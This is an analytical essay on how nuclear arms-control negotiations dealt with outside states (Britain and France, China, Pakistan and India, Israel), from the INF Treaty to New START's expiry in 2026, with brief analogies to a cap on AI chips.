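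The two sides could disagree about what to count even when every missile was known. An SS-20 had three warheads that could hit separate targets. A French missile had one warhead, and a British missile had several that all fell on the same target. So 162 SS-20s could have hit 486 targets, three times as many as the British and French missiles they were meant to balance could have hit. Andropov offered in 1983 to count warheads instead of missiles, and in October he lowered his figure to about 140 SS-20s.

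The American negotiators refused all these offers. They argued that they could not bargain over other countries' weapons, and that the Soviet Union was claiming a right to match all its rivals combined. Britain and France refused too. In September 1983 President Mitterrand told the United Nations that France might join talks once the two largest arsenals were much closer in size to France's, if some other conditions were met. The British government took a similar position. China gives much the same reason today for staying out of talks.

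The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. The talks resumed in 1985 under a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1986 he still wanted Britain and France to promise not to expand their forces. According to the American record of his meeting with Reagan in Reykjavik that October, he dropped the subject as a concession.

One allied force, West Germany's 72 older Pershing missiles, did affect the final text. The United States held the warheads for them, and Moscow wanted the missiles gone. They could not go into a treaty between two other states, so in August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to dismantle them once the superpowers had scrapped theirs. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December. The two countries eliminated 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, while Britain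 and France kept everything they had.

Soviet policy changed between the walkout and the treaty, though nobody had learned anything important about British or French forces in that time. Gorbachev wanted to remove American missiles that could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, and he still had thousands of long-range warheads to deter Britain and France. The British and French forces left out of the treaty were small compared with the Soviet forces he kept.

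### China's missiles and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China was not a party to the treaty and built such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that China had more than 2,000 missiles and that the treaty would have banned about 95% of them if China had joined. His figures were estimates, but nobody seriously doubted that China had a large force of missiles in the banned range.

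Russia had complained about other countries' missiles before the United States did. In October 2007 the two governments jointly invited all states to adopt the treaty's ban, but no country with a large missile force accepted. China had little reason to accept, since it would have had to scrap most of its missiles, while the United States and Russia had already given up theirs.

In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, citing both Russia and China. The formal notice of February 2019 mentioned only Russia. The United States accused it of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, a charge it had first made publicly in 2014. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) says competition with China was part of the reason the INF Treaty ended, because the United States wanted more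 freedom to deploy missiles in Asia.

The treaty ended in August 2019, and the United States tested a missile it had banned about two weeks later. It has since sent launchers of that kind to the Philippines. The two governments agreed in February 2026 to deploy more missile systems there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). So the United States used its freedom from the treaty against China. But Russia's breach gave the United States a legal case for leaving and the support of its European allies, and it might not have left without them. China's secrecy hardly mattered, because the United States would have had the same complaint even if China had published a complete list of its missiles.

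### Empty seats and the end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire in February 2021, and the first Trump administration wanted any agreement that followed to include China. At talks in Vienna in June 2020, the American negotiator put Chinese flags in front of empty seats. CISAC's *What comes after New START?* recounts that China called this "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing". The next month, a Chinese official, Fu Cong, said China would gladly join if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level.

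The Americans also asked Russia for a verified one-year freeze on all warheads. Russia accepted the freeze but rejected verification. President Biden then extended New START for five years without China.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended the whole treaty in 2023. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for one more year after the treaty expired. *Four options for arms control after New START* (Woolf, 2026) points out that Putin did not offer to resume the exchanges of data and notifications.

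Trump first called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Liang (2026) reports that Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov promised six days later to respect the limits for as long as the United States did. American and Russian officials had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, but an American official said later in February that he knew of no such agreement.

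On 6 February, China's ambassador for disarmament refused to join negotiations "at this stage" and urged the United States to respond positively to Russia's offer. China had a clear interest in the two larger arsenals staying limited while its own grew.

China's main argument is that the countries with the largest arsenals should make cuts first. A Chinese government paper of November 2025, which Woolf quotes, calls on them to make "drastic and substantive reductions". Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, cites estimates by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI of 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 620 for China. China also objects to discussing transparency, and according to CISAC, both China and Russia worry about future American missile defences. None of these reasons depends on how well outsiders can count Chinese warheads.

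### Secrecy, growth and Russian non-compliance

American officials cited both Russia and China as reasons for letting New START's limits lapse. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as arguing that Russia had already stopped implementing the treaty and that the United States could soon face two nuclear equals instead of one. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, objected to the speed of China's build-up and to Russian weapons that the treaty did not cover. On China, both men focused more on the growth of its arsenal than on its secrecy.

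The United States extended New START in 2021 but not in 2026. China was secretive in both years, so secrecy alone can't explain the change. Between those years, China's arsenal grew from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads by American estimates, and Russia ended inspections. The United States also had a different president in 2026, which makes it hard to say how much each of the other two changes mattered.

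| Obstacle | 2021 | 2026 | What would remain if it disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's secrecy | present | present | a fast-growing Chinese force and no inspections in Russia |
| China's growth | just becoming visible | over 600 warheads, perhaps 1,000 by 2030 | no inspections in Russia |
| Russian non-compliance | inspections paused because of the pandemic | treaty suspended for three years | American concern about two rivals at once |

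Secrecy made the growth of China's arsenal more alarming. In mid-2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite images found about 120 new missile silos under construction in western China, which Beijing had not announced. China has also never said how large its force will eventually be. Unlike the current number of warheads, that depends on decisions Chinese leaders may not have made yet, so satellites can't reveal it.

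This leaves room for very high forecasts. On 30 September 2025, Trump told American generals that China would match the United States in nuclear weapons within five years. Schneider treats this as newly released intelligence and infers that China is adding about 200 warheads a year instead of 100, but a line in a speech is weak evidence for that. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, notes that Trump more recently put the Chinese arsenal at four or five hundred, which is below his own military's estimate.

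Even at the higher rate, China's build-up is a poor reason to reject a one-year limit. China would add 100 to 200 warheads in that year, about 3% to 5% of the American total, and the United States could have dropped the limit afterward. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told the Senate that facing China's build-up and a rapid Russian one at the same time would be worse.

A better argument against the offer concerns Russia. Nobody has inspected Russia's missiles since March 2020, and Schneider thinks Russia may have secretly put extra warheads on them. He has no direct evidence and is a long-standing critic of the treaty, but without inspections the United States couldn't easily prove him wrong. A limit without checks would therefore have been weak even if China had no nuclear weapons.

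### Where matters stand in late 2026

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

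The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out the usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts first. This may be a sign of movement, but an omission is weak evidence. China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If Trump's account is accurate, China responded to a request to stop building by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, more than half the American arsenal.

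Russia has revived its old demand that nuclear talks take account of British and French weapons. In October its spokesman, Dmitri Peskov, proposed talks with the United States that would include those weapons in the count but leave China out, as Gestión's *Rusia acepta retomar las negociaciones sobre el desarme nuclear con Trump* reported. A Russian senator, Alexei Meshkov, argued in December that negotiators should add up the whole Western arsenal, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Kommersant puts the French arsenal at about 290 warheads and the British at 225. Both countries refuse to take part because their arsenals are much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

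The two demands are incompatible. If Russia may have as many warheads as the United States, Britain and France combined, its limit is the American limit plus 515. If the United States may have as many as Russia and China combined, its limit is the Russian limit plus 620. No pair of limits meets both conditions, however accurately the states declare their warheads. CISAC asks whether Washington would instead accept an agreement that let Russia and China each have as many weapons as the United States, which seems just as doubtful.

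Lewis proposes limiting missiles and bombers instead of the warheads they carry. The United States, Russia and China would each promise to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers in total, the old New START limit. States can count missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but a warhead limit would need inspections that China has never accepted.

| Country | Deployed missiles and bombers | Room below 700 |
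|---|---|---|
| United States (2022) | 659 | 41 |
| Russia (2022) | 540 | 160 |
| China (2025) | about 492 | about 208 |
| China, if every launcher holds a missile | about 642 | about 58 |

Outsiders don't know how many of China's silos are empty, so the Chinese total is uncertain by about 150. This wouldn't matter under a limit of 700, because China is below that either way, but under a limit of 600 the three countries would have to find out what is in the silos. The choice of what to limit, and at what level, can therefore keep an unknown from mattering.

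Lewis admits most of its weaknesses. One missile can carry several warheads, so China could still approach American numbers. The figures for the United States and Russia are four years old. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

The Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, suggests in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Britain and France join a freeze on the size of all five nuclear forces. A freeze would postpone the argument about equality, because nobody would have to agree on final numbers yet. But China would have to stop expanding its arsenal while it was still far behind, which it has so far refused to do. Kimball acknowledges that there are still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format.

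### Pakistan and India's existing plutonium

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The obvious forum was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members decide by consensus. From the start they disagreed about whether the treaty should also cover material that states already had. In 1995 a Canadian diplomat, Gerald Shannon, got them to accept a negotiating mandate that left the question open, so any member could raise it later.

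This compromise did not lead to a treaty. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998. China then refused to negotiate on the ban unless the conference also took up weapons in space, and in 2004 the United States announced that it no longer thought the ban could be effectively verified. In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme of work that included the negotiations. Pakistan joined that consensus but then blocked the programme from starting, and has held up negotiations ever since.

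Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would lock in an Indian advantage. India does not publish its military stocks. Independent estimates suggest that the two countries have broadly similar amounts of material in weapons or set aside for them. But India has also separated several tonnes of plutonium from used power-station fuel and keeps it outside international inspection. At the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms for a weapon, each tonne would be enough for 125 bombs. India says it intends to use this plutonium as reactor fuel. The material is less convenient for weapons than plutonium made for the purpose, but it is still usable.

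The problem got worse for Pakistan in 2008, when the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on trade with states outside the NPT. India could then import uranium for its power stations and save its own for weapons. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption but did not get one.

Other governments have mostly waited. The General Assembly set up a group of experts from 25 countries, which met in 2014 and 2015, and a second group followed in 2017. Both groups discussed definitions and ways to verify a ban, but neither could negotiate a treaty, and Pakistan took part in neither. Supporters could take the treaty to a forum without a consensus rule, but a ban without Pakistan would have little appeal for India, and perhaps for China.

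A precise Indian declaration would probably not end the dispute. A large declared stock would give Pakistan proof of the advantage it complains about, while a small one would weaken Pakistan's argument but still let it doubt that the declaration was complete. Pakistan has also gained from the delay, expanding its plutonium production from one reactor to four while the conference was stuck. Its fear of India's stock may be sincere, but a state that wanted time to catch up would behave the same way.

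The earlier delays had nothing to do with Pakistan, so India's stock, whether unknown or merely uncounted, explains at most part of the failure.

If A and B proposed a ban on new AI chips that left existing ones alone, a state with few chips could object, as Pakistan did, that the ban would lock in its disadvantage. It could object even if every state's stock were public.

### Israel's undisclosed arsenal and the Middle East zone

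Israel has never confirmed or denied that it has nuclear weapons. Its standard statement is that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. Outside estimates often put its arsenal at about 90 warheads, though some are several times higher. Israel has not joined the NPT, so it is not required to make a declaration to anyone.

Iran and Egypt first proposed a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1974. In 1990 President Mubarak of Egypt widened the idea to include chemical and biological weapons. Arab governments want Israel to give up its nuclear weapons and join the NPT as part of creating the zone, but Israel wants peace and recognition by its neighbours first. A regional working group on arms control, set up after the Madrid peace conference of 1991, broke down in 1995, largely because Egypt insisted on discussing Israel's nuclear programme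 and Israel refused.

That same year the members of the NPT had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely. Arab states were reluctant to agree while Israel remained outside it. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for the zone, and the conference adopted it alongside the extension. Egypt and its allies accepted the extension in return for this promise about Israel, which Israel itself had never made.

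They have pressed for the promise to be kept ever since. In 2010 the NPT's members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012. The United States called it off that November, saying the region's governments had not agreed on conditions for holding it. Israel attended informal preparatory meetings with Arab states in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014. In 2015 the five-yearly review of the NPT ended without an agreed document after the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a deadline for a new conference. The General Assembly then called a conference by majority vote. The conference first met in November 2019 and has met in most years since, without Israel or the United States.

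Egypt also used the chemical weapons treaty as leverage. It refused to sign when the treaty opened in January 1993, and has said it will not join while Israel remains outside the NPT. Israel signed the chemical weapons treaty but never ratified it. Egypt had hoped that other Arab states would hold out too, but nearly all joined, including Libya, Iraq and eventually Syria. Egypt's refusal has therefore put little pressure on Israel, and has kept inspectors out of Egypt, which used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s.

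The size of Israel's arsenal plays a small part in negotiations over a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons. Arab governments would object to ten warheads as well as to 200. They want Israel to acknowledge the weapons and accept an obligation to give them up. Israel's silence helps it avoid that demand and spares the United States an awkward question about why it opposes other countries' weapons programmes but not Israel's. If Israel published a number, the zone might become harder to negotiate, because neighbouring governments would find officially acknowledged weapons harder to tolerate.

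If Israel ever agreed to disarm, inspectors would have to reconstruct about sixty years of plutonium production at the reactor near Dimona, much as they reconstructed South Africa's production of enriched uranium.

### What negotiators did about the outsider

Negotiators in these cases had four main options: exclude the outsider's forces from the limits, compensate a party for them, wait until the outsider changed its position, or widen the membership. The last column in the table gives a judgment on whether the outcome would have been different if the outsider had published an accurate figure for what it held.

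| Case | Response | Outcome | With an accurate figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France, 1972 | exclude; Moscow claims compensation alone | agreement | no change |
| Britain and France, 1981–83 | Moscow demands compensation | talks collapse | no change |
| Britain and France, 1986–87 | exclude | treaty | no change |
| China and the INF Treaty | invite others in, then withdraw | treaty ends | probably no change |
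| China and New START | seek wider membership | limits expire | perhaps, if it included a future ceiling |
| India's stocks | wait for consensus | no negotiations | probably no change |
| Israel and the Middle East zone | wait, then meet without Israel | no zone | probably no change, or worse |

Exclusion is the only response in the table that led to an agreement. It worked because the two parties kept arsenals so large that a few hundred British and French missiles could not upset the balance between them. The parties to a strict AI cap would not have a comparable margin over states outside the agreement.

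Compensation failed because it gives one party a higher limit than the other, which a government finds hard to defend at home. It came closest to working in 1972, when the Soviet Union had the higher submarine limit and each government could explain the difference in its own way. Kohl's promise about the Pershings was more useful because it avoided an argument over how many weapons on one side are worth an extra weapon on the other. An ally can sometimes persuade an outside state to make a separate commitment of this kind.

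Waiting let any state that was content with the delay block an agreement. Pakistan could produce more plutonium while the conference did nothing, and Israel could keep its arsenal without explaining it. Attempts to widen membership failed when the invited state had to give up more than it would get. China would have lost nearly all its land-based missiles under the INF Treaty. Under a three-way warhead limit, it would have had to accept permanent inferiority, inspections, or both.

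Other political factors therefore explain most of these outcomes. New START is the strongest case for the effect of uncertainty about an outside state, because American planners had to allow for a Chinese force with no stated upper limit. China could have eased that worry without admitting inspectors by announcing a ceiling of, for example, 1,000 warheads. The United States might not have believed it, but satellites could have shown whether China was building launchers for many more. The announcement would not have resolved Russia's refusal of inspections, so New START's limits might still have expired.
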